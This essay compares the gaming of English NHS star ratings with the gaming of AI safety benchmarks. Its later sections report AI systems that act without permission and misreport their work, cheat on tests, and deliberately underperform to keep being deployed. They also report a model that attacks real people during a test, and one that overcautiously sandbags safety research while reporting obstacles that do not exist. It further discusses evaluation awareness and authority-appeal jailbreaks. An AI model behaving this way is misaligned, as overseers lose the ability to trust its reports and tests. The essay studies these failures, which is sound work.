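An NHS trust is an organisation that runs services such as hospitals or ambulances. Until 2000, governments usually responded to a failing trust by giving it more money. The English government wanted to reward success instead, and from 2001 it published annual ratings of zero to three stars. The ratings began with acute hospitals, then expanded to ambulance services in 2002 and to every type of trust in 2003. By the middle of the decade there were about 600 trusts.

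The consequences were severe enough for critics to call the system "targets and terror". Trusts with three stars received more freedom from central control, while those with none were publicly humiliated (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*). In the first year, the Health Secretary called the twelve hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Nurses at one hospital with no stars asked for changing rooms because strangers accosted them in the street when they were in uniform.

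The rating used about 50 kinds of targets and indicators, but a few "key targets" mattered most. The rest belonged to a "balanced scorecard". One key target for ambulance trusts in 2004–05 was to reach immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. A trust that did so in fewer than 65 percent of cases received six penalty points, which was enough to give it zero stars whatever its other results. A trust that managed between 65 and 74 percent received two points. Managers had much less to fear from the scorecard. Until the final year, a trust's result on it depended on how other trusts did, so managers could not tell in advance what a given performance would earn.

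### What improved

The largest improvements were in waiting times. In 2002, 23 percent of patients in accident and emergency departments spent more than four hours there. Between April and June 2004, only 5.3 percent did, although more people were using the departments. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, also found evidence that patients were more satisfied.

The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not adopt star ratings, which makes their waiting times for planned hospital admissions a useful comparison with England's. According to official figures, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than twelve months at the end of March 2003, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. The Scottish figures left out large numbers of patients who were waiting, so the true gap between Scotland and England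 may have been wider.

All four countries were spending much more on health care in these years. Bevan and Hamblin cite research finding that differences in total funding did not explain the differences in performance. They also cite several studies, including a detailed econometric comparison of England and Scotland, which found that England's performance on waiting times improved dramatically and outstripped performance elsewhere.

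#### Ambulances with and without penalties

Ambulance services provide a closer test, because some of a trust's response times affected its rating a great deal, some a little and some not at all. Call handlers sorted emergencies into category A (possibly life-threatening), B (serious) and C (neither). Bevan and Hamblin report how many of the English trusts (32 in the first year and 31 afterwards) met each standard. The first ambulance ratings covered 2001–02.

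| Standard | Role in the rating | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 24 | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| 95% of B and C calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Scorecard, dropped in 2004 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 75% of B and C calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

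Performance followed the penalties closely. The number of trusts that met the eight-minute target for category A rose from 3 to 26, while the number that met the same standard for less urgent calls never changed. A general improvement in management or a larger budget would probably have affected both.

The table also fits a mild version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Trusts did not abandon their less urgent patients, but from 2001–02 onwards fewer trusts met the scorecard standard each year. On the standard with no penalty, the lowest figure for any trust fell from 40 percent in 2001–02 to 27 percent in 2004–05. Some of this decline was deliberate policy, because the purpose of sorting calls was to reach the most urgent patients first.

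Wales had the same eight-minute target as England and sorted its calls in nearly the same way, but its government did not publish star ratings. When the Welsh service missed the target of 75 percent, the government lowered it to 65 percent and then to 60 percent, and the service missed those too. The Welsh service spent more per person than rural services in England. Scotland, which had until 2007–08 to meet the target, was also reaching fewer than 60 percent of these calls in time.

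#### Why publicity mattered

These comparisons cannot separate the effect of bad publicity from the effect of sacking people. An American experiment that Bevan and Hamblin describe comes closer to isolating the effect of publicity. Judith Hibbard and her colleagues published a report that ranked 24 hospitals in Wisconsin by deaths and complications, and advertised it widely. They gave a second group of hospitals a private report on their own performance and a third group no report. The hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve than either of the other groups.

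Managers of the hospitals with poor results acted because they were worried about reputation. Patients had not forced them to act, since these hospitals did not lose market share. New York's public reports on heart bypass surgery had a similar effect. Hospitals that the reports named as unusually poor worked to improve, while mediocre hospitals that escaped attention largely ignored the data.

By 1992, New York had the lowest death rate after bypass surgery of any American state, adjusted for how ill the patients were. But researchers found that reporting death rates gives hospitals and surgeons a reason to turn away difficult cases. A surgeon who does so can improve her figures without operating any better, and the patients she refuses may be the ones who would have benefited most from surgery.

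### How trusts met their targets

English hospitals found several ways to improve their four-hour figures without improving emergency care year-round. Surveys by the British Medical Association found that many had drafted in extra staff or cancelled planned operations while inspectors measured their performance. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of coming in. A waiting ambulance cannot answer another call, so one trust could meet its target by making another trust's target harder to reach. The ratings encouraged this because they assessed each trust separately.

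Another target required hospitals to find a bed for emergency patients within twelve hours of deciding to admit them, so that nobody spent the night on a trolley. One response was to put the trolleys in hallways and call them beds. Hood and Piotrowska, who studied similar tactics in government accounts, call this "creative categorization". It is hard to prevent because someone has to decide what counts as a bed, and that person often has something to gain.

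#### Calls that arrived at exactly eight minutes

The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected the NHS at the time, found that staff at one ambulance service had "corrected" late response times to less than eight minutes. It then examined the records of every ambulance trust in England. In accurate records, the number of calls declines fairly smoothly as response times get longer, but in some trusts, calls clustered just below eight minutes and almost disappeared just above it.

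The inspectors tested whether chance could explain the gap. They fitted a line to the calls that took between seven and eight minutes and used it to predict how many should have taken between eight and nine. In most of the suspicious cases, the recorded number was outside the range that they would have expected 95 percent of the time. They concluded that about a third of trusts had altered times. (One trust had a spike at every whole minute, but that was because its staff often rounded times when they entered them by hand.)

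Exposure did not always stop the practice. The inspectors named Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders in 2003. Auditors later found that between April 2005 and July 2006 its control room staff had changed the response times of nearly 600 category A calls. By then the service had changed its leadership at least twice.

#### Waiting lists

In 2001, the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. The adjustments ranged from junior staff following incorrect procedures to what looked like deliberate manipulation. Four trusts had discovered the problem themselves, but the other five cases were identified only after outsiders applied pressure.

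The Audit Commission, another public auditor, then made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002. It found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. The evidence of deliberate misreporting is the better guide to gaming, because a hospital with an old computer system can make many honest mistakes. Three out of 41 is about 7 percent, but even if the auditors had chosen the trusts at random, the true share across England could have been from about 3 to 19 percent.

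The auditors did not find every case. The University of York's *York research reveals problems with NHS star ratings* (2005) describes a hospital that manipulated its data to get a better rating, and others that timed cancellations so they would not count.

The problem also occurred outside England. Managers of American veterans' hospitals had a target of fourteen days for appointments and bonuses for prompt treatment, but too few staff to meet the target. Business of Government's *Can performance measures create undesired behaviors?* (2019) describes how workers at the Phoenix hospital falsified waiting times. Investigators found similar practices at other veterans' hospitals, and the Secretary of Veterans Affairs resigned in 2014.

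### How much of the improvement was real

Critics of targets can point to many tricks, but these examples don't show how much of the reported improvement was due to tricks. Bevan and Hood accept that the reported gains were dramatic, but argue that nobody had checked the data systematically enough to say how far they were genuine, or how far losses elsewhere had offset them.

Surveys that asked emergency department patients how long they had waited provide an independent check on the official figures. In 2004–05, hospitals reported dealing with 96 percent of patients within four hours, but only 77 percent of surveyed patients reported waits that short. In the survey, 23 percent waited too long, nearly six times the official 4 percent. Patients may misremember or count from a different moment, but a 19-point gap is too large to accept the official figure without question.

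The surveys also contain evidence in the target's favor. Two years earlier, only 69 percent of patients had said they waited less than four hours. Patients have no reason to improve a hospital's figures, so the rise of eight points is fairly good evidence that waits did get shorter, even though too many people still waited more than four hours.

The inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic alterations to ambulance times would have raised a trust's performance by at most 6 percent, while improvements since 1999 were as large as 20 percent. If we read both figures as percentage points, a trust with the largest improvement and the largest alterations still had a real gain of 14 points. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that star ratings produced substantial improvements. London's service, for example, went from reaching 40 percent of category A calls within eight minutes to just over 75 percent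 after it adopted an improvement plan.

The inspectors' estimate covers only altered times. A trust can also raise its percentage by changing which calls it counts. Suppose it reaches 700 of 1,000 category A calls in time, or 70 percent. If it then moves 67 of the 300 late calls to category B, it has reached 700 of 933, or 75 percent, which meets the target. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues were doing something like this. The inspectors found hard evidence of it only once, but a later government audit reported that some trusts had changed the urgency of calls after the event.

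Trusts differed widely in how many emergencies they put in category A, but those differences are a less convincing explanation of why most trusts improved over time. They persisted from 2001 to 2005, and a trust that always uses a generous definition gets the same benefit every year.

#### Faster ambulances and saved lives

Even a real improvement in response times is only a means to saving lives. The government justified the eight-minute target by estimating that it could save as many as 1,800 lives a year among people under 75 who have heart attacks. Bevan and Hamblin trace the reasoning to a study of Scottish patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital and who were reached by an ambulance within 14 minutes. Of these patients, 6 percent lived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that 8 to 10 percent would have survived if help had come within eight or five minutes.

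This is a serious argument for speed, but not for eight minutes in particular. Arriving just after eight minutes lowers a trust's percentage, even though the patient's chances do not suddenly change at that point. According to the inspectors, ambulance staff commonly felt that if they arrived a moment late and saved the patient, the system would count it as a failure. An urgent request from a family doctor did not count as category A, so it could receive lower priority than a less serious call that did. The estimate of lives saved also assumed that response times would keep their old relationship with survival, but under Goodhart's law such a relationship tends to break down once the measure becomes a target.

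The evidence therefore suggests that the gains in speed were mostly real, but it is harder to infer from them that more lives were saved. Bevan is not neutral, since he led the inspectorate's work on developing the star ratings before he returned to academia. But he also co-wrote the best-known critique of the ratings, and his later work with Hamblin presents the evidence for both sides.

### Stars and the quality of care

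Hospitals' star ratings were much worse at representing overall performance than targets were at shortening waits. In *Hospitals' star ratings and clinical outcomes*, Rowan, Harrison and colleagues compared the 2001–02 ratings of 102 hospital trusts with the death rates of their critical care patients.

Rowan and colleagues found no statistically significant association between trusts' star ratings and mortality among critical care patients after allowing for each patient's risk of dying. A difference as large as the one that remained after this adjustment would arise by chance about 40 percent of the time. Before the adjustment, mortality was about 4 percent lower in trusts with three stars than in trusts with none, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the trusts had different kinds of patients. University hospitals were more likely to have three stars (52 percent did, compared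 with 29 percent of other hospitals), and patients in higher-rated trusts tended to be less severely ill when they entered critical care.

Comparing hospitals' star ratings with their raw death rates would have made the ratings look like a good guide to survival, because the higher-rated hospitals had healthier patients.

The study covered only one kind of care and could have missed a weak link between star ratings and results. Rowan and colleagues had not expected to find a link, because a large hospital contains many services of different quality and the ratings depended mostly on measures such as waiting times. They accept that the stars may reflect results in other departments, but their evidence shows that a patient could not assume they do.

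#### Could another score do better?

Hospitals seem to have something like a general level of quality. *Variations and inter-relationship in outcome from emergency admissions in England* compared death and readmission rates for many common conditions, using nearly 2.5 million emergency admissions between 2005 and 2010. It found that a hospital's results for one condition were strongly associated with its combined results for the others, after adjustment for patients' risks. Something about the whole hospital, such as its staffing or organisation, probably affects patients with different illnesses.

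A score built from patients' outcomes might therefore have represented emergency care better than the stars did. But the study only observed hospitals, and no manager's job depended on the results. The correlation might weaken if a ministry made managers' jobs depend on such results and hospitals began to avoid patients who were likely to die.

Even a score for a single disease, which covers far less than the English stars did, can fail to show where patients are most likely to survive. Aspberg, Kahan and Johansson (2024), in *Lack of associations between hospital rating and outcomes in patients*, followed Swedish patients who had been in hospital with a heart attack or a closely related condition. They found no association between a hospital's ranking score for this care and its patients' mortality, and at most a weak one with readmissions.

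### Pressure without a summary score

The English government used the same stars to put pressure on managers and to inform the public. A single grade helped put pressure on managers because newspapers could print it, staff understood it, and a minister could use it to decide whom to dismiss. Hibbard found in a laboratory study that people were more likely to use comparative data when a ranking made the best and worst performers easy to see.

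The star rating was less useful to a manager who wanted to know what to fix. Bevan and Hamblin report that the rules for separating two stars from three were so complex that trusts struggled to understand why their rating had changed. The ambulance figures suggest that managers responded to the key targets inside the rating, which they could have done even if nobody had combined those targets with 40 or so other indicators.

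Scotland's experience supports this. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a 2014 summary of Bevan's research, reports that Scotland later matched England's performance by holding its health service more strictly to account for its targets. It does not attribute the change to a Scottish version of the star ratings. Evidence from one country is not conclusive, but it suggests that much of the benefit came from clear targets with consequences.

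By then, Bevan had concluded that targets with sanctions work when they accurately measure an important part of performance and are hard for managers to manipulate. Where a target is only a rough proxy, as in policing, he thought gaming could make the service worse. This rule is sensible but can be hard to apply. LSE lists ambulance response times among the good examples, although about a third of English ambulance trusts had altered their recorded times.

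Defenders of public rankings also have evidence from schools. Wales stopped publishing exam league tables, and researchers in Bristol concluded that its pupils' grades at 16 became worse than those in England as a result. Since the tables ranked schools by these grades, this is good evidence that rankings raise the measured result. It is weaker evidence that English pupils learned more, because drilling for the exams could also have raised their grades.

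A ministry that wants shorter queues may therefore do well to attach consequences to waiting times, provided that someone independent checks the records and monitors the care that the target leaves out. But patients choosing a hospital needed to know about more than waiting times. In 2002, the star ratings gave them some reason to expect a shorter wait at a hospital with three stars than at one with none, but no good reason to expect a better chance of survival if they needed critical care.

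## Whether AI safety scores are gamed

About a third of English ambulance trusts altered their recorded response times while managers' jobs depended on them. AI developers could be expected to do something similar if they have something to gain or lose from a safety score, know roughly what the test contains, and have an easier way to pass it than making the model safer. The model itself may also behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested, as hospital staff do when they know someone is measuring them.

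### What a bad score costs

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Cancelling a release is a serious consequence of a bad test result, but no public aggregate score was involved. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company's decisions also draw on monitoring of training and internal use, and on AI agents that search for misbehaviour. The episode is evidence against the most cynical view of developers, since a company willing to game its own tests could presumably have found a way to pass them.

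Public scores have weaker consequences. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that organisations use AILuminate to decide whether a system is ready to deploy and to set goals based on the best performers. Doing this turns the grade into a target, but it isn't clear how many organisations do. China's national standard gives developers a more direct motive, because it sets a pass mark for a service's outputs. The main consequence of an F in the AI Safety Index is embarrassment, though that was enough to make Wisconsin's hospitals work harder.

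Most public safety scores therefore seem to put less pressure on developers than the star ratings put on hospital managers. That could change quickly if governments or large buyers began to require a minimum grade.

### Training on public prompts

Anyone can download the datasets behind HELM Safety, so developers can read the exact prompts in the test. A model may learn these prompts by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which may include published benchmarks. A developer can also deliberately train a model on the benchmark's prompts paired with refusals.

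Suppose a safety test includes a prompt asking for a letter that tricks a pensioner into revealing her bank details. A model trained on the test's prompts learns to refuse that one, but still writes the letter when a user phrases the request differently. The training has raised the model's score without making pensioners any safer.

But training on similar prompts isn't always gaming. If a developer writes thousands of new requests about fraud and the model learns to decline fraud in general, its score and its safety improve together. To distinguish this from gaming, testers need prompts the developer has never seen.

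#### New prompts for an old benchmark

*AIR-BENCH LIVE* (Naphade, 2026) provides such a comparison. The original AIR-Bench prompts had been public since July 2024. *AIR-BENCH LIVE* used AI models to rewrite all of them in more realistic language and added 21 risks from recent laws and policies to the original 314. Half of the new prompts also open with an appeal to authority, a common jailbreak. The same AI judge then scored 14 models on both sets, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. These are seven of the results for English prompts.

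| Model | Change | 2024 prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.20 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Kimi K2 | −0.19 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.09 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.02 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The average score across all 14 models fell by only 0.06 on the new prompts. If the models had mostly memorised the old prompts, their scores should have fallen much further, so this is good evidence that memorised wording does not account for much of their scores.

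Some of the fall must also come from the new prompts being harder. Meta released Llama 3 8B in April 2024, three months before the original prompts came out, so the model could hardly have trained on them, yet its score fell by more than the average. However, the project instructed its prompt-writing model to make the harmful intent clear, which may have made some new prompts easier to refuse and so hidden some memorisation.

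Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 are harder to explain. Among the twelve models that scored below 1.00, Kimi K2 came second on the old prompts and seventh on the new ones. Memorisation would produce a fall like that, but so would a particular vulnerability to appeals to authority. Separately scoring the new prompts with and without those appeals would help distinguish between these explanations.

The two perfect scores, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, provide no evidence about memorisation because they measure filters on the companies' services, which blocked every new prompt before it reached the model. The filters may also block many harmless requests, but the project did not measure this. They blocked every prompt even in a category about automated decision-making, where most of the other models complied nearly every time.

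The comparison also can't detect when a developer trains a model for the benchmark's categories instead of its wording, because that would raise scores on new prompts in the same categories as much as on the old ones. This training would be gaming only if the model became no safer, or less safe, in areas that the benchmark leaves out.

### Secret prompts

As a precaution against gaming, MLCommons has one set of AILuminate prompts for practice and a hidden set for official grades. Developers can use the practice set to look for weaknesses, but a model can't have memorised the hidden prompts unless someone has leaked them. A model that does much better on the practice prompts than on the hidden ones has probably learned the practice prompts too well.

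Only the prompts are secret, though. The standard for marking responses is public, so developers know the twelve hazards, the kinds of user the prompts imitate and the rules for a pass. Under the rule on specialised advice, for example, a developer could train a chatbot to end every medical answer with a suggestion to see a doctor. That would raise its grade on the secret prompts without making its advice more accurate, and it would be far easier than teaching the model medicine.

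Some of the companies that AILuminate can grade have inside knowledge of its design. Ghosh and colleagues' paper lists employees of NVIDIA and Meta among its main authors, and one of the working group's three chairs works for Google. The group chose the hazards by consensus. Their expertise probably makes the benchmark better, and nothing suggests that they have misused what they know, but they have an advantage similar to the one a hospital manager would have had from helping to write the star ratings.

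A secret prompt also becomes less secret with use. To test a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the prompts there. The developer could record them, so the tester depends on the developer's promise not to look. Replacing the prompts regularly, as *AIR-BENCH LIVE* is designed to do, reduces this risk, but scores from two different years may then differ because the prompts have changed. The project avoided this problem by running every model on both sets of prompts.

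Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the prompts for mistakes or repeating the official test, so they have to trust MLCommons instead of the developers.

### Choosing what to publish

A developer can improve its published record without changing the model, by choosing which accurate results to report. Suppose a new model is no safer than the last one, and its result on each of ten unrelated benchmarks is equally likely to rise or fall. There is an 83 percent chance that the developer will have at least four improvements to announce.

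It is hard to find out whether developers withhold unfavorable safety results, because proof would require the unpublished results. A missing result is weak evidence, since a developer may leave out a benchmark because it is broken or saturated.

Submitting several versions of a chatbot works in a similar way. Suppose a grade of "Very Good" requires fewer than 120 violating responses, and a developer has several equally safe versions that average 130, with chance typically moving the count by about 11 in either direction. A single version has about an 18 percent chance of earning the grade. The best of ten has an 86 percent chance, and the best of 27 is almost certain to earn it.

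Chatbot Arena ranks models' capability by showing users two anonymous answers to a question and recording which they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that the Arena had let a few companies test many versions in private and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

The same companies could select their best safety scores in the same way. This would be even easier on a benchmark with public prompts, because a developer can run the test privately as often as it likes without permission. The motive is probably weaker, since a high place in the Arena attracts customers and few people choose a chatbot for its refusals. A lucky score is also easier to expose on a public benchmark, because an outsider who repeats the test on the released model will tend to get its ordinary result. *The Leaderboard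 Illusion* shows that developers will select results when a ranking matters to them and the rules allow it, but it is an inference that they do the same with safety results.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described recent examples in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next, because more capable models are better at spotting inconsistencies.

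Noticing a test is not the same as behaving differently in it. A careful driver may notice a speed camera and drive past it at the speed she was already doing. If test and real tasks are otherwise alike, the error in a test result depends on two differences:

misbehaviour in real use − misbehaviour in the test = (suspicion in the test − suspicion in real use) × (misbehaviour without suspicion − misbehaviour with suspicion)

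Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96 percent of test runs and 10 percent of real tasks, and that suspicion cuts its rate of misbehaviour from 3 percent to 1 percent. The test will show a rate of about 1.1 percent, while the rate in real use is 2.8 percent. If suspicion has no effect, both rates are 3 percent, however often the model suspects a test. If suspicion makes the model behave worse, the rate in the test will be higher than the rate in real use.

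A buyer therefore can't judge from the 96 percent figure how far to trust the test. Anthropic's own audits are a little more useful for this. They found internal signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

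#### Why a model would respond

Training can lead a model to game a test even if the model has no motive to do so. Developers reward models for passing automatic checks, and a model can learn to pass a check without doing the task, as the safety company Gray Swan explains in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. In Gray Swan's own benchmark, the rate of such cheating ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 10 percent or more for models from several other companies.

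AISI found similar behaviour in tests of hacking ability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models broke the rules unprompted, in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs. Great skill at hacking makes a model look more dangerous, so successful cheating would have made the models look less safe. The cheating looks more like a habit of trying to pass any test than an attempt to appear safe.

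There is some evidence of behaviour closer to a hospital manager's. The overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes an evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The model mentioned Apollo by name in its reasoning, described scenarios as traps for testing alignment, and deliberately underperformed to preserve its deployment. This is one model in artificial scenarios, but it shows a model changing its results because of their possible consequences.

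People could also instruct a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers this possibility, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A developer that did this would be gaming the score, just as if it had falsified the figures.

### Behaviour inside and outside the test

Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen made the most direct comparison, in a study that OpenAI cites and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes. They took a test of whether models respect warnings while they work, and matched it with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The six models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of test runs and 5 to 24 percent of real ones.

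All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Gaming would have produced the opposite result. The researchers' explanation is that much depends on how a model interprets the test's purpose. The models succeeded 61 percent of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 23 percent of the time when they mistook it for a test of resistance to prompt injection, perhaps because they treated the warning as an attacker's trick.

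The study's test cases and real cases match only approximately, and the researchers did not assign the guesses, so harder cases may have caused both the wrong guesses and the failures. Still, a gap in the same direction for all six models is unlikely to be due to chance.

OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models. Close comparisons are riskier. If two models behave equally well in real use, but one does 10 points worse on the test than in real use and the other does 37 points worse, the second will score 27 points below the first on the test. A regulator with a fixed pass mark could fail both for behaviour that is rarer in practice than in the test.

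#### Changing what the model believes

A better way to isolate the effect of suspicion is to keep the task the same and change only the suspicion. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic tried this. Researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that represented ideas such as fake or suspicious content, and suppressed them while the model worked through test scenarios. The model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Awareness of being tested therefore explained only part of its good results. The suppression may also have made the model worse at recognising suspicious content and so easier to fool, which could itself cause misbehaviour.

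In another Anthropic experiment, the effect went the other way. Qi and colleagues trained a model on badly designed graded tasks that rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that this model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but could be led to help when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. Ordinary safety prompts would have missed the problem. The researchers chose the worst training tasks they could find, so the experiment shows that a model can behave worse when it expects to be graded, but not how common this is in models that people use.

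A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks the situation isn't real.

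That advice is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a test can exaggerate misbehaviour, because a bad test result can overstate how often a failure happens and still reveal a failure that does happen. Their models also suspected a test in up to 24 percent of real cases, so if suspicion makes a model behave worse, it will sometimes do so in real use.

### Less work under a safety label

A model's effort can also depend on what a task appears to be for. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about its model GPT-6 Astra. When staff used the model for safety research, they had noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. The researchers then prepared pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research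 on making AI more capable.

GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the hidden grading items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the capability version, according to passages thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such gap. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that leaving out open refusals reduced the gap only to 5 points, but leaving out every run in which the model expressed even a brief ethical doubt reduced it to 0.75 points. It also reports that the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards the model for its results.

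OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically underperforming, and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. That fits the finding that telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. The comparison without ethical doubts is less conclusive than it looks, because the safety wording may have caused the doubts.

This shows that changing a task's label can alter a model's results without the model admitting it. It is not gaming in the usual sense, since the model did not raise a score. Someone who measured GPT-6 Astra's coding ability on tasks labelled as capability research would overestimate how much it would help with safety research. The hidden grading items also mattered, because a researcher who relied on the model's own account of its work could have concluded that the tasks were impossible.

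### How far the comparison with hospitals holds

Experiments have shown that some AI models, like hospital staff, behave differently when they believe they are being tested or graded. Hospitals that game a target make their figures look better, so a reader can correct for this by marking the figures down a little. An AI safety score has no such simple correction, because the error can go either way. The six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study, for example, looked worse in the test than at work.

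The case against developers relies more on inference. They can train on public prompts and choose which results to publish, and some have chosen among their results on the Arena, where doing so could improve their ranking. There is no comparably direct evidence that developers have gamed safety scores, and *AIR-BENCH LIVE* suggests that memorised prompts have not inflated most of the scores it examined by much.

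The experience of English ambulance trusts suggests that this could change, because their performance closely followed the penalties. If a regulator made a minimum grade a condition of sale, developers would probably work harder on the hazards in the test, and some would look for easier ways to pass. Some tricks would be harder to hide than they were for the ambulance trusts, because anyone with access to a model can repeat a test on public prompts, while an ambulance journey can't be repeated.

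## How an audit could test a safety score

A score can mislead readers even when the procedures behind it are flawless. An auditor therefore has to check that the publisher followed its own rules and also run tests that could show the score doesn't represent overall safety.

The auditor should also set the pass marks before she sees any results. If she sets them afterwards, she can choose marks that suit her client, or mistake a chance result for a real one. Wang and colleagues, for example, saw a trade-off between two kinds of safety in seven models, but it had disappeared by the time they had tested 18. Even with marks set in advance, a sound score can fail by chance. If each of seven independent tests wrongly fails a sound score 5 percent of the time, about 30 percent of sound scores will fail at least one. A single narrow failure is therefore a reason to repeat that test with new data.

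The plan below is for auditing a chatbot score that its publisher says measures overall safety. The pass marks are invented, and another score might need different ones.

| Test | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | The publisher can write down a claim that evidence could contradict |
| 2. List the hazards | Every hazard covered by the claim has at least an imperfect measure |
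| 3. Vary the weights | The same system leads under at least 95% of random weightings |
| 4. Look for one dimension | One dimension predicts hidden results within 0.01 of the best log-loss, and no components pull in opposite directions |
| 5. Sample what the score omits | The score's correlation with the omitted hazards is at least 0.5, even at the low end of its 95% range |
| 6. Write new items | The pass rate falls by at most 2 points, after allowing for difficulty |
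| 7. Compare with incidents | Systems with better scores have fewer serious incidents for the same amount of use |

### The claim and the list of hazards

The first test is to ask the publisher exactly what a reader may conclude from the score. Some safety benchmark developers doubt there is a clear answer. One developer interviewed for the study *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) said it was generally unclear what a good or bad result meant, except that a company could say its product was okay.

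*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) specifies which claims its safety scores can support. Its method is for organisations, such as a Norwegian public agency, that must choose between chatbots when there is no safety benchmark in their language. One AI model plays the user, and another judges the conversation. Under a written "claim contract", the scores support comparisons between chatbots only if the scenarios, the marking rules and both of these AI models stay the same. The contract rules out any claim that a chatbot is safe in general or that the scenarios cover every hazard.

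The contract also requires the share of critical failures to appear next to the average. The judge gives each conversation 0 to 4 points, where 0 is a critical failure, and the average is rescaled to a maximum of 100. Over 100 conversations, a chatbot with 95 perfect results and five critical failures scores 95. A chatbot with 80 perfect results and 20 that are one point short also scores 95. A buyer who saw only the average would not know that the first chatbot had failed critically five times.

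A comparison also needs evidence that the score reflects the chatbot and not mainly the test setup. Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary models with copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed. In the configurations they considered reliable, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model had at least an 89 percent chance of outscoring a run of the altered copy. The choice of chatbot explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of simulated user or judge, though both also mattered. A single run of an ordinary model was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs, so a five-point gap between two single runs is very weak evidence of a real difference.

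If the publisher can't state a claim that evidence could contradict, the audit can stop there. Passing this first test shows only that the claim is clear enough to check.

For the second test, the auditor lists the hazards the claim covers and marks each one as well-measured, poorly measured, unmeasured or excluded. The list should come from a source other than the score's own categories, because a hazard the designers forgot would otherwise be missing from both. One such source, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), divides the risks of advanced AI into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. A chatbot score based only on harmful requests mainly covers deliberate misuse.

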